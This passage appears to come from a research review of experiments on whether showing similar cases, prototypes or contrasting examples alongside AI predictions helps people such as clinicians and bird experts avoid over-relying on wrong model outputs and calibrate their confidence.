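The three matching photographs may have caused over-reliance by persuading experts to abandon what they knew. Spitzer and colleagues suggest another possibility, that mismatched photographs reduced over-reliance by making the model's error easier to see. Experts rely on recognising patterns, and a visible break in the pattern may have led them to return to their own answer. In that case, people who saw only the prediction might have accepted the model's wrong answer just as often as those who saw matching photographs. The experiment cannot separate these two possibilities, because everyone saw an explanation.

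The birds themselves could also explain part of the difference. If a search across all species returns three photographs of the wrong species, the query bird probably looks like that species, so the wrong prediction is probably more plausible than when the search returns a mixture. Experts may have accepted the wrong predictions more often because those birds were harder to identify, regardless of which photographs they saw. To rule this out, researchers would have to show different neighbours for the same bird.

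Contradictory photographs sometimes also showed the correct species. In one case the model mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler, but all three neighbours were Tennessee warblers. An expert who recognised them had a good, specific reason to reject the prediction.

The design also makes wrong predictions with contradictory neighbours more common than they would be in many real systems. When a system finds neighbours using the classifier's own last layer, they tend to share the classifier's mistakes. Experts would then more often see a wrong prediction with neighbours that support it, the combination in which they did worst.

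### Accurate explanations of wrong diagnoses

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) included predictions without explanations, but its explanations were heat maps and written text, so it is only indirect evidence about the effect of showing reviewers similar cases. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were mostly not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays: 20 with the model's suggestion alone, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The model, a neural network that also generated the written explanations, was right on 70 percent of the X-rays.

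Three radiologists rated how factually correct each explanation was, which is a different standard from the one in the bird experiment. A written explanation may accurately describe a shadow on the X-ray and still present it as evidence for the wrong disease. The closest equivalent among retrieved examples is an older X-ray that does resemble the new one but comes from a patient with a different condition.

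Kayser and colleagues call a highly rated explanation of wrong advice "misleading" and a poorly rated explanation of right advice "confusing". When the advice was wrong and the text explanation was in the better-rated half, participants agreed with the advice about 10 percentage points more often than they did with no explanation. In the misleading and confusing cases together, heat maps lowered participants' accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation.

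Participants had good reason to trust advice that came with an accurate explanation, because in this experiment wrong advice generally came with less accurate ones. They were misled in the minority of cases where an accurate explanation led to a wrong conclusion. Neighbours that usually agree with a model when it is right pose the same problem when they also agree with a wrong output.

Participants' preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. They preferred written explanations and thought the model with heat maps was less accurate, although the same classifier made every prediction. When the advice was wrong, however, they were 6.2 points less accurate with text alone than with heat maps alone.

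### Good advice with a bad explanation

In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) studied the opposite error, in which a bad explanation turns people away from good advice. They gave 22 master's students in artificial intelligence 19 logic puzzles, with answers and written explanations from a simulated version of ChatGPT. Thirteen of the answers were right, but six of those had misleading explanations. In one puzzle, the system correctly picked "flowers" as the odd word out but explained that the other words were colours, when they were names of flowers.

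Students did better on the puzzles where a right answer came with a good explanation. A randomly chosen score from that condition is higher than one from the other condition about 79 percent of the time. Bad explanations lowered the weakest students' scores the most. Confidence did not differ significantly between the conditions, which Cabitza and colleagues take as a sign that the students did not notice the bad explanations. With only 22 students, the study could easily have missed a real drop in confidence.

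The larger problem is that the good and bad explanations were for different puzzles, so students may have done worse with bad explanations partly because those puzzles were harder. No student saw the right answers without an explanation, so the experiment also can't show whether a bad explanation is worse than none.

Cabitza and colleagues describe faulty explanations as incoherent, meaning that they don't fit the advice, or irrelevant, meaning that they don't help anyone understand the case. They used puzzles to test explanations that were coherent but irrelevant. Pneumonia films that match a clear film only because of a scanner mark are also coherent but irrelevant.

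The scheme works less well for neighbours that contradict a prediction, because it classes every incoherent explanation as misleading, even a relevant one. If the model wrongly predicts pneumonia and the closest cases are all clear, those cases are incoherent with the advice, but the radiologist needs to see them.

A bad explanation may also harm a reviewer's later decisions. *Don't be Fooled* (2024) tested wrong written explanations in a study where 160 people identified architectural styles. According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, people who received them did worse both with the AI's help and when they later worked without it. The experiment did not use similar cases as explanations, but reviewers also learn from the cases they see. A medical resident who studies mislabelled cases might repeat the error with later patients.

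People do not reliably distrust a bad explanation. *Explaining the Unexplainable* (Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues, 2024) compared potentially misleading explanations with the prediction alone, on a task where people could hardly assess the answer. People who saw the explanations trusted the system more and changed their answers to match its prediction more often. Other studies have found that nonsensical explanations reduce trust. The results probably differ because people must know something about the task to recognise nonsense.

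### Cited sources in dermatology

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) examined a newer kind of retrieval. Its system, CORA, is a language model that searches a medical library, answers a question and displays the passages it cites. In the experiment with physicians, these passages came from treatment guidelines and a dermatology textbook. The library also held 7,936 published case reports, which would have been much closer to examples of similar cases, but the physicians did not see them.

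Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they gave their own answer, saw CORA's answer with its passages, marked whether each passage supported that answer, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The table covers the questions on which either the physician or CORA was initially right, but not both.

| Physician's view of the passages | Adopted CORA's right answer (RAIR) | Kept a right answer when CORA was wrong (RSR) |
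|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians who saw no support for the model's wrong answer almost always rejected it. Those who thought they saw support abandoned their own correct answer about two-thirds of the time. The overall RSR of 65 percent combines both groups, so it does not show this difference.

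The analysis of wrong advice covers only 48 decisions, 23 of them with apparently supportive passages. The 95 percent intervals are 17 to 53 percent for the 35 percent figure and 79 to 100 percent for the 92 percent figure. These intervals are wide but far apart, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

It is harder to tell whether the passages caused physicians to trust the answers. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already found the answer convincing may have read the passages more generously. They were instructed to judge support separately from correctness, but people can't always do that. If they were convinced before they rated the passages, the table shows which physicians CORA had persuaded, not how the passages affected them. Nobody saw CORA's answers without passages, so the overall effect of the passages is also unknown.

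Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle this question. Researchers would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or only match their topic, and would show some answers without passages. The same design would also work for similar cases, and would provide both comparisons missing from the bird experiment.

CORA was right in 171 of the 219 decisions in the table, so the physicians should not have trusted it less across the board. It was right 84 percent of the time when a physician saw support for its answer, and still right 67 percent of the time when the physician saw none. Physicians ended with the right answer in 141 decisions, 30 fewer than if they had always switched to CORA's answer. They passed up 61 corrections and gave up 17 right answers for CORA's wrong ones. In 15 of those 17 cases, the physician had marked at least one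 passage as supporting the wrong answer.

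## Do examples make reviewers' confidence track the model's accuracy?

Examples can change how sure a reviewer feels as well as which answer they give. A doctor who doubts a diagnosis can order another test or ask a colleague, and one who feels certain probably won't. Doubt is therefore useful when the answer is wrong. Calibration is how closely a reviewer's confidence in an answer matches the chance that it is right. A display that makes reviewers more confident may leave their calibration unchanged or make it worse.

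### Why higher confidence is not calibration

Suppose Ana and Ben each judge 100 cases and get 70 right. Ana reports 70 percent confidence on every case, so she is calibrated. Ben reports 90 percent, so he is overconfident by 20 points. If adding examples raised Ana's confidence to 90 percent but she still got 70 right, researchers could report a large gain in confidence even though her confidence had become less accurate.

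Ana's confidence still doesn't help anyone find her 30 errors, because it is the same on every case. Cara also gets 70 right, but she reports 90 percent confidence on 60 cases, of which 54 are right, and 40 percent on the other 40, of which 16 are right. She is calibrated too, and a colleague who rechecked only her 40 doubtful cases would find 24 of her 30 errors. A simple way to see the difference is to compare confidence on right and wrong answers:

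$$\text{confidence gap}=\text{mean confidence when right}-\text{mean confidence when wrong}$$

| Reviewer | Mean confidence | When right | When wrong | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| Ben | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| Cara | 70% | 79% | 50% | 29 points |

In most experiments with examples, participants rate their confidence from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7 instead of giving a percentage. A rating of 4 out of 5 does not mean an 80 percent chance, so these experiments can show whether the confidence gap grows but not whether people are overconfident.

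Some studies instead compare reviewers' confidence on cases the model got right with their confidence on cases it got wrong. That is a different comparison, because a reviewer who rejects a wrong prediction has good reason to feel confident.

### Confidence after seeing similar images

The Zurich dermatology study split confidence in the more useful way. Its nine readers rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5, first alone and then with six labelled similar images, which also raised their accuracy considerably. Gassner and colleagues report these averages:

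| Diagnosis | Confidence without similar images | Confidence with similar images |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 3.35 | 4.03 |
| Wrong | 2.72 | 2.90 |
| All | 3.11 | 3.86 |

Readers became slightly more confident in their wrong diagnoses and much more confident in their right ones. The gap between the two grew from 0.63 to 1.13 points, and it grew for eight of the nine readers. Average confidence rose by 0.75 points. It would have risen by only about 0.14 points if readers had given more right answers at their old levels of confidence, so most of the rise came from readers feeling surer of their answers.

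The small rise in confidence in wrong diagnoses could be due to chance. Confidence rose for five readers and fell for four, and a rough 95 percent interval for the average change is −0.2 to +0.6 points. One resident's confidence rose from 2.26 to 3.33, which would be worrying in a clinic if it persisted over more cases.

The wrong diagnoses also differed largely in number and kind between the two readings, with about 340 in the first and 136 in the second. If readers mainly corrected the errors they had been least sure of, the remaining errors would be ones they had been more confident about from the start. Average confidence in wrong diagnoses could then rise without anyone becoming more confident about any particular lesion. Some of the added confidence may also come from seeing the same lesions again.

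We can learn little about over-trust from these averages, because the similar images seldom pointed to a wrong diagnosis. Gassner and colleagues do not report confidence separately for the lesions where the images did point to a wrong one, and a reader could be well calibrated overall but badly overconfident on those lesions.

Confidence is also a poor guide to which reader is more accurate. When shown the similar images, one resident was right on 96 percent of lesions with an average confidence of 3.45, while another was right on 79 percent with an average confidence of 4.06.

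In the fetal ultrasound experiment, clinicians' confidence rose from 3.18 unaided to 3.33 with the model's predictions, and to 3.39 when prototypes were added. The second increase was statistically significant, but the accompanying improvement in accuracy was not. That increase in confidence was also tiny, equivalent to a one-point rise on about 4 of the 65 images, and by then the clinicians were judging the same images for the third time.

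In the last stage of the study by Nicolson and colleagues, clinicians who had found the prototypes helpful gave more ratings of 2 and 4 and fewer of 3, while the others mostly stayed at 3. The researchers suggest that the first group used the prototypes to calibrate their confidence.

Confidence ratings must vary to track accuracy, but variation alone isn't enough, because clinicians who gave a 4 to their worst estimates and a 2 to their best would produce the same spread. The paper does not report whether estimates rated 4 were closer to the true age than those rated 2, which is the comparison needed to test the suggestion.

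Trust in the model, by contrast, fell if it changed at all. When prototypes were added, agreement with "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.30 to 3.00 and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" went from 2.50 to 3.10, though neither change was significant. But over the whole study, clinicians became less comfortable with the idea of using such algorithms in their own practice, with ratings falling from 4.30 to 3.50. People can evidently become more confident in their own answers while growing warier of the model, so a confidence rating can't be used to measure trust.

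### Confidence that rises on right and wrong advice alike

Recent experiments with other kinds of explanation give some reason to doubt that reviewers' confidence will track the model's accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles first alone, then with an AI's answer, and finally with both the answer and an explanation. The explanation was either text written by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heat map from a smaller network.

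| Step | Accuracy | Confidence out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| With the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| With the answer and an explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

In Cohen and colleagues' study of 27 people, the AI's answer improved accuracy and the explanation did not. Only the explanation raised people's confidence. The study found no significant evidence that the explanation's effect depended on whether the AI was right, but the sample was too small to rule this out.

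*The explanation makes sense* (2026) reports a similar result from a task in which people labelled news articles with help from a GPT model. Their confidence rose by 0.46 points when the model's label matched the reference label and by 0.45 when it didn't. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people were slightly more confident when an AI's advice was correct, but explanations did not change their confidence. Without an explanation, confidence averaged 5.86 out of 7 on correct advice and 5.70 on incorrect advice. With an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, the averages were 5.80 and 5.76.

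None of these experiments showed people similar cases. If the labels of similar cases contradict the model's prediction, they can give a reviewer a concrete reason to feel less sure.

Several of the displays described earlier put a confidence score beside the examples, so if people feel more confident with such a display, the score may be the reason. In a randomised experiment, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that people's confidence in themselves moved towards the confidence the AI stated, and that this shift could persist after the AI was gone. Telling people immediately whether each decision was right reduced the effect.

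### Trust in a leaf classifier

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020) report the most favourable results for examples in *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?*. They had 33 staff at a US national laboratory decide whether to follow a classifier's suggestions about the species of a leaf. The classifier, a linear support vector machine, was 71 percent accurate, and it was right on 20 of the 27 leaves in each condition. After every decision, participants learned whether it had been a good one.

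To choose examples, the method links each training leaf to its closest neighbours, typically eight. It then finds the shortest paths outwards from the query leaf through these links, stops each path at the first leaf of another species, and drops paths that never reach one. The screen therefore shows leaves of the predicted species and the nearby leaves where the species changes. Yang and colleagues arranged these in a grid, a tree or a network, and drew each leaf as a photograph or a circular chart of the 14 measurements the classifier used.

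Yang and colleagues count following a wrong suggestion as overtrust. Every display reduced overtrust and increased the share of good decisions compared with the suggestion alone. The effects the paper quotes are large, at about 1.0 and 0.8 standard deviations. People shown photographs made good decisions almost every time. The charts worked less well, even though they showed exactly what the classifier measured.

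This contrasts sharply with the bird-naming experiment, in which examples seemed to make people give up more right answers. The comparison groups probably explain much of the difference. Everyone in the bird experiment had a reference picture of every species, so people could check a suggestion even without examples. Yang's participants saw one leaf of each species during training, and without examples they had to judge a name such as "hazel" largely from memory, so the examples also gave them reference pictures.

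People made more good decisions, and their self-confidence rose by about 0.8 standard deviations. Yang and colleagues measured self-confidence by asking how "comfortable" people felt with each decision, because the word "confident" had confused people in a pilot test. They averaged these ratings over all 27 leaves, so the results don't show whether people felt less comfortable with their wrong decisions.

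A second measure, a "trust meter" that participants could move between −100 and +100 at any time, comes closer to the question. The researchers recorded whether it went up or down before people learned if the classifier had been right. It tended to rise on correct suggestions and fall on incorrect ones, and examples strengthened this tendency somewhat. With photographs, people lowered the meter on wrong suggestions, but with charts they hardly adjusted it until the feedback arrived. Trust therefore followed the classifier's accuracy when people could read the examples, at least on a task where they were told the answer every time, as radiologists seldom are.

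### What clinicians and lay people say they trust

Results were more mixed among clinicians checking prescriptions. *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration* (Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 41 doctors and pharmacists used a mock-up of an AI tool that offered four kinds of explanation, including similar cases. Naiseh's doctoral thesis, *C-XAI* (2021), gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Each practitioner judged ten prescriptions, two with each kind of explanation and two with none, and rated the AI after each one.

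Examples raised the rating for how easy the AI was to understand from 1.99 to 3.38 out of 5. Its competence rating stayed at 2.89, and its reliability rating barely changed. One practitioner said that examples resembled what clinicians do in practice but were "not a proper explanation". Only explanations of what would have changed the AI's recommendation significantly raised its competence rating.

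The practitioners' decisions changed more than their statements about reliability. They agreed with the AI on 41 of 82 prescriptions without an explanation and on 56 of 82 with examples, and their right decisions rose from 49 to 59. Each extra agreement adds a right decision if the recommendation was correct and removes one if it was wrong. So if the mix of correct and wrong recommendations was the same in both conditions, about 12 or 13 of the 15 extra agreements were with correct advice and 2 or 3 with wrong advice.

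Naiseh and colleagues say in their highlights that explanations can introduce over-reliance, but those numbers only weakly support this for example-based explanations. The thesis found no significant difference between conditions in how often practitioners accepted wrong recommendations, but it included so few decisions that it could easily have missed one. It also doesn't report trust ratings separately for correct and wrong recommendations, so we can't tell from the ratings whether trust followed accuracy.

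An experiment on food shows how poorly such ratings can match performance. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, asked people whether the fat content of a meal exceeded a given percentage. A simulated AI, right 75 percent of the time, gave its answer with either four pictures of meals it classed as similar or a list of ingredients it had recognised. Sixty-five people used both kinds of explanation.

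Participants trusted the AI more with ingredient lists (3.68 out of 5, against 3.44 with examples), and 63 percent preferred the lists. But choosing the lists for that reason would have left more errors uncaught. When the AI was wrong, participants were right 63 percent of the time with examples and only 48 percent with lists. When the AI was right, they did about equally well with either.

The simulated errors may have been unusually easy to see in pictures. In one, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the examples made the error visible. Neighbours chosen by a real classifier often look more like the query case than these examples did. Buçinca and colleagues also had a group that saw the AI's answer without an explanation, but they report that group's accuracy only across all meals (68 percent, against 74 percent with explanations), so it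 is unclear how much examples helped, compared with no explanation, when the AI was wrong.

Another 183 people did a mock task with the same meals. They knew the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. They trusted the AI more with examples than with the other explanation, the opposite of the result in the real task, but predicted its decisions equally well with either. Buçinca and colleagues argue that the mock task forces people to study the explanations, which they can skip when they only want the right answer.

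Thinking aloud had a similar effect. Of 11 people who described their reasoning as they did the real task, 8 preferred examples. Many of them said examples made errors easier to spot, yet they agreed with wrong answers more often when they saw examples. Some didn't notice that the meal differed from the four pictures, or thought the match was close enough.

### Are wrong predictions less convincing?

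A closely matching example might make any prediction convincing, right or wrong. Gates, Leake and Wilkerson tested this in *Cases are King* (2023) with a system that predicts whether someone leaving a pub is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It bases each prediction on the most similar person in its records, comparing features such as the amount drunk, the length of the visit and whether the person had eaten. Eighty-nine people, mostly with a background in science or technology, each rated 12 predictions and the cases behind them. About half of the predictions were wrong, and participants were not told which.

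The similarity of the earlier case and the correctness of the prediction both affected how convincing people found the explanation and how much they would trust the system in future. Ratings appear to have been higher for more similar cases and correct predictions, but Gates and colleagues treat the direction of these effects as suggestive and leave it for further study.

If wrong predictions were less convincing, the examples may not be the reason. Most adults have some idea how much alcohol puts a person over the legal limit, so they could have doubted a wrong prediction without seeing any earlier case. Everyone also rated the same 12 cases, so a few unusual cases could account for the difference.

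Adding a counterexample, the most similar person with the opposite result, made the explanation less convincing and lowered trust. Gates and colleagues consider this a drawback. It could help a reviewer catch errors if ratings fell more for wrong predictions than for right ones, but the paper reports only the average fall. Participants also did not make their own judgement about the driver, so a lower rating does not show that anyone would have rejected the prediction.

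The handwritten-digit experiments are better evidence on this point because the researchers separated ratings of right labels from ratings of wrong ones. The examples mainly changed how convincing the wrong labels looked, so the choice of examples can widen or narrow the difference between the two sets of ratings.

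## Which ways of showing examples reduce over-trust?

Neighbouring examples from the predicted class can make a wrong prediction look right, so researchers have tried adding cases from rival classes, leaving out the prediction, or letting reviewers explore the model's neighbours themselves. All of these designs give reviewers more to do, and the usual objection is that they will slow reviewers down or make them doubt correct predictions. Testing this objection requires comparing the designs with showing the prediction alone, which few experiments have done.

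### Cases for each answer and no recommendation

If a system shows examples but no prediction, reviewers have no wrong prediction to accept. In *Never tell me the odds* (2024), Cabitza, Natali and colleagues tested a tool that retrieves similar cases for each possible answer without recommending either. They call these cases "pro-hoc" explanations because they replace the advice instead of following it.

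Sixteen orthopaedists (ten spine specialists and six residents) looked for vertebral fractures on 18 X-rays. They first answered alone and rated their confidence. The system then used cosine similarity to find the two closest X-rays with the diagnosis the doctor had just given and the closest one with the opposite diagnosis. For example, a doctor who answered "fracture" saw two confirmed fractures and one healthy spine. The doctors then gave a final answer.

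Accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 percent, which is not a significant change. The doctors changed only 16 of their 288 answers. The published rates allow us to work out the changes for each group:

| Doctors | Decisions | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 180 | 10 | 2 |
| Residents | 108 | 1 | 3 |
| All | 288 | 11 | 5 |

If each change were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least as uneven as 11 helpful changes to 5 harmful ones would occur about one time in five. The tool did little damage, since the doctors kept 222 of their 227 right answers, but they also kept 50 of their 61 wrong ones. The display may have encouraged them to keep wrong answers, because two of the three cases it showed supported the doctor's first answer whether or not that answer was right.

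Cabitza and colleagues estimate that the tool prevents about one mistake in every 50 decisions, which fits the net gain of 6 in 288. Their claim that it saved specialists one mistake in every six diagnoses can't be right, because that would mean 30 fewer mistakes in 180 decisions, and the specialists corrected only 10. That figure comes from a formula that compares the size of the improvement with the differences between doctors, not from a count of mistakes.

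Residents rated the similar cases as more useful than specialists did, although no resident became more accurate. Judging from the published sensitivity and specificity, the net gain of six correct answers came from one more fracture found and five fewer false alarms. A missed fracture is usually worse than a false alarm, because a false alarm leads to a further scan that should settle the question. For one X-ray with a fracture that is hard to see on plain film, the most similar cases came from healthy spines and could have misled the doctor.

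Nobody in this experiment saw a model's prediction, so the experiment can't show whether the design is better than advice alone. Nobody took a second look without similar cases either, and a second look alone might have produced some of the same corrections. The paper does not report how much time the cases added.

Leaving out the model's prediction also withholds any useful information it contains. In the 2020 dermatology experiment, showing the network's probabilities improved accuracy, but showing similar images from every class did not. If the model is accurate, a hospital that hides its predictions could cause more errors than it prevents by reducing over-reliance.

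*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) describes a system that also makes no recommendation and shows the evidence for and against an option only if the user asks. This could save time on easy cases, but people who are confident in a wrong answer may not ask for the evidence.

### The closest case from each likely class

Nguyen and colleagues keep the model's prediction but show it alongside the most likely alternatives. Their method, probable-class nearest neighbours, takes the closest training image from each of the model's top-ranked classes.

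The right answer is usually among a classifier's top few choices. The initial bird classifier ranked the right species first for 85.9 percent of photographs and in its top five for 97.5 percent. So when its first choice was wrong, the right species was among the next four about 82 percent of the time.

The researchers also used these images to improve the classifier's own answers. They trained a second network, the comparator, to judge whether two photographs show the same species. Its training included pairs of different species that the classifier tended to confuse. For a new photograph, the system works as follows:

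1. The classifier gives each species a probability.
2. The system finds the closest training photograph for each of the ten likeliest species.
3. The comparator scores each of these against the new photograph, from 0 to 1.
4. The system multiplies each probability by the matching score and ranks the species again.

One photograph showed a lazuli bunting, which the classifier had ranked third:

| Species | Classifier | Comparator | Product |
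|---|---|---|---|
| Indigo bunting | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Blue grosbeak | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Lazuli bunting | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.16 |

Multiplying moved the lazuli bunting to first place. Across the test photographs, accuracy rose from 85.83 to 88.59 percent. The comparator was necessary because cosine similarity is bad at separating birds that look alike. Ranking the likeliest species by cosine similarity alone gave 60.20 percent accuracy, compared with 87.72 percent for the comparator alone. Any display that picks its neighbours by cosine similarity in a classifier's features may have the same problem.

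In the user study, each person judged 30 labels, with five photographs beside each one. People who saw five species rejected more wrong labels than those who saw only the predicted species, but they also rejected more right ones. They were still better at telling right labels from wrong ones, since their acceptance rates for the two differed by 29 points, compared with 13 points for the other group. Showing plain neighbours has often failed to produce this improvement.

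If reviewers behaved the same way at the system's real accuracy, they would catch about 31 more errors per 1,000 labels and reject about 99 more correct labels, or roughly three needless rejections for each extra error caught. With a model that is right 95 percent of the time, there would be about eight needless rejections for each extra error caught. If a rejection only sends a scan to a second radiologist, three may be reasonable for catching a missed tumour, but eight would be a lot of extra work for a busy department.

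The study had no group that saw the label alone. In the 2022 bird experiment, people who saw a label and a confidence score without neighbours had a gap of 31 points, about the same as people who saw five species in this study. This suggests that showing rival species might only undo the harm of showing the predicted species alone. But the comparison is loose. Plain neighbours produced a gap of 29.5 points in 2022 and only 13 in this study, so the photographs or participants must have differed a good deal.

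The full system took only 0.06 seconds of computing time per photograph, though this was about seven times as long as the classifier took. The time people need to compare five species matters far more, but the paper does not report it.

### Contrasting the prediction with its rivals

*The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) compared two kinds of examples in a study of 1,150 users of QuickDraw, an online game in which people draw an object and a neural network tries to recognise it. "Normative" examples show typical drawings of one class, while "comparative" examples show similar drawings from other classes.

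When the network failed to recognise a drawing, people who had seen normative examples felt they understood the system better and rated its ability higher. Comparative examples did not always improve people's opinions of the system. Cai and colleagues suggest this may be because these examples sometimes exposed the network's limitations and surprised people.

Comparative examples therefore seem better for reducing over-trust. A higher opinion of a system that has just failed is not obviously good, and a display that exposes the system's limitations gives people a reason to check its output. But the experiment can't show whether they would have checked. The users knew what they had drawn, so they would not have accepted a wrong guess, and the reported results are about their opinions of the network.

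Two experiments compared contrasting examples with advice alone, with conflicting results. In the leaf experiment described earlier, Yang and colleagues found that showing similar leaves from other species alongside the predicted species reduced overtrust. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) tested contrastive examples and contrastive rules on decisions about managing diabetes. Both types of explanation seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong, and neither improved their decisions compared with no explanation.

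Participants in the leaf experiment could see the difference between two leaves at a glance, and feedback after every decision may also have helped them. A contrast may be much harder to check in a diabetes case described by numbers, and a reader who can't check it may take it as another reason to follow the advice.

Later work hasn't settled this. The 2025 experiments on skin lesions and Kannada digits showed only images from the predicted class. Either experiment could usefully have added a group that saw one image from each likely class.

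### Examples as training

Reviewers could also learn where a model is weak before they start relying on it. In *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI*, Lee, Ng and colleagues (2024) tried this with therapists who assess stroke patients. The therapists watched videos of patients lifting a hand to the mouth as if to drink. They judged how far the patient could move and whether the patient compensated, for example by leaning to one side. A neural network scored the same movements.

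The researchers first interviewed ten therapists, who ranked similar cases as the most useful explanation for getting to know the model, narrowly ahead of explanations of what would change its score. They said this was partly because a set of similar patients is easier to interpret. The researchers then built a map of the training cases where a therapist could select the ones closest to a patient. For each case, the map showed an image of the patient, how well the model had done and how closely human therapists had agreed. A therapist could therefore discover that the model often failed on similar patients.

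Sixteen therapists used two versions of the system in random order. One explained the network's scores by showing the three most important features, and the other also showed the map of similar cases. With each version, the therapists judged eight videos before and after seeing the network's score, which was wrong for four of the videos. The table shows the change in F1, an accuracy score out of 100 that balances missed cases against false alarms.

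| Version | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Features | +4 | −11 |
| Features and similar cases | +1 | −7 |

In the study by Lee and colleagues, the similar cases reduced the loss from wrong scores by 4 points, but they also reduced the gain from right ones by 3. Lee and colleagues conclude that the similar cases led to better reliance on the network. If these changes held in practice, however, the version with similar cases would do better overall only with a network that is right less than about 57 percent of the time. The actual networks had F1 scores of 82 and 77.

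The changes may be too unreliable for that calculation to matter, since each entry in the table is based on only 64 decisions, from 16 therapists judging four videos each. The other results suggest that the similar cases had almost no effect. Therapists accepted wrong scores in 4.9 percent of all decisions with the similar cases and 5.6 percent without them, a difference of about one decision in 128. They rejected right scores equally often with and without them. The paper's discussion attributes a 2.7 percent increase in right decisions to the similar cases, but its table of results shows 0.7 percent.

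More encouragingly, therapists took an average of 45 seconds per assessment with the similar cases and 60 without them, contrary to the objection that examples slow reviewers down. People who already understand a model may need less time to decide whether to believe it. However, the timer ran from when therapists reviewed the video to when they submitted a score, so it may have missed time they spent exploring the map beforehand. Some therapists also found the interactive parts confusing.

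Everyone saw feature-based explanations, so no group received advice alone to compare with training. The experiment also mixes training with help on the case at hand, because the map showed the neighbours of the patient the therapist was about to assess. To test training by itself, researchers would have people study examples and then assess new cases without them.

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment, reported in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*. They gave 15 skin-lesion cases to 418 people representative of the UK population, and separated the effect of expectations set in advance from the effect of the model's performance as people then experienced it. Lee's experiment can't separate the two, because a therapist who became more cautious might have done so because of the map or because half of the network's scores were wrong.

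### Changing the input and watching the neighbours

A reviewer who doubts a prediction might want to know what the model would do if the case were slightly different. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) describes an editor for the heartbeat display mentioned earlier, which can show neighbours from any class. A physician can stretch, compress, amplify or dampen all or part of the recording. A new row of neighbours then appears below the old one, with lines linking the cases that appear in both.

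Eleven physicians and three medical students tried three displays and talked through their reasoning. One showed the prediction with its probability and highlighted the important parts of the recording. Another showed the neighbours, and the last added the editor. Participants saw 12 heartbeats with each display, and the model was wrong on four of the 12. The table shows how often participants agreed with the model.

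| Display | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted features | 64% | 73% |
| Neighbours | 70% | 48% |
| Neighbours with the editor | 67% | 50% |

With highlighted features, participants agreed with wrong predictions slightly more often. Showing neighbours reduced agreement with wrong predictions by 25 points (95 percent interval roughly 5 to 45) without making people reject more of the correct ones. The editor added no measurable benefit, even though participants always used it last, when they had the most practice.

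The recordings of participants' reasoning suggest why the neighbours helped. With highlighted features, seven participants leaned towards the right answer and then persuaded themselves that the model's wrong answer was correct. One began to call a heartbeat abnormal, saw that the model had labelled it normal, and then found features that fitted that label. With neighbours, a participant rejected a wrong prediction of "normal" because the heartbeat lacked a small wave that the normal neighbours had and the abnormal ones also lacked. Most of the neighbours were normal, but the participant found the right answer by comparing the heartbeats.

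The main drawback seems to have been indecision. Participants who didn't agree with a wrong prediction often wanted more information about the patient before answering, and the study counted this the same as disagreement. Asking for more information would be sensible in a clinic, but it would also mean another test. The paper doesn't report times for each display. No participant saw the prediction without an explanation, so the neighbours may have reduced over-reliance below what advice alone would cause, or may only have avoided extra harm from the highlighting.

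The editor can also make people more confident in a diagnosis for a bad reason. One participant thought the model had classified a heartbeat as ventricular, a type of abnormal beat, because it was narrow. When the participant stretched the beat, its neighbours changed to mostly normal, as expected, and the participant became more confident in the diagnosis. But ventricular beats typically have a broad main spike, as another participant pointed out. Correctly predicting how a model will respond shows that a person understands the model, but both can still be wrong about the patient. In the bird-naming experiment, examples likewise helped people predict the classifier's suggestions but did not help them reject the wrong ones.

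Rare conditions also caused problems. Only 2.7 percent of the training heartbeats were supraventricular, another abnormal type, and the model classified just 70.5 percent of those in the test set correctly. Edits that should have moved a heartbeat towards a rare type sometimes produced more normal neighbours instead. Participants then appropriately relied on the model less, but they didn't realise that the archive held too few similar cases until the researchers explained this after the session. Showing the number of stored cases of each type on the screen would be a simple improvement.

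Participants seldom opened the editor when the neighbours all looked alike and had the same label, because they saw no need to check. Some of the medical students didn't use it because they couldn't think of anything to test. If reviewers open the editor only when they are suspicious, it will do little about the errors that are hardest to spot from similar cases, those in which every neighbour's label matches the wrong prediction. Suresh and colleagues suggest that the system could propose edits itself, starting with the small changes that alter the prediction most.
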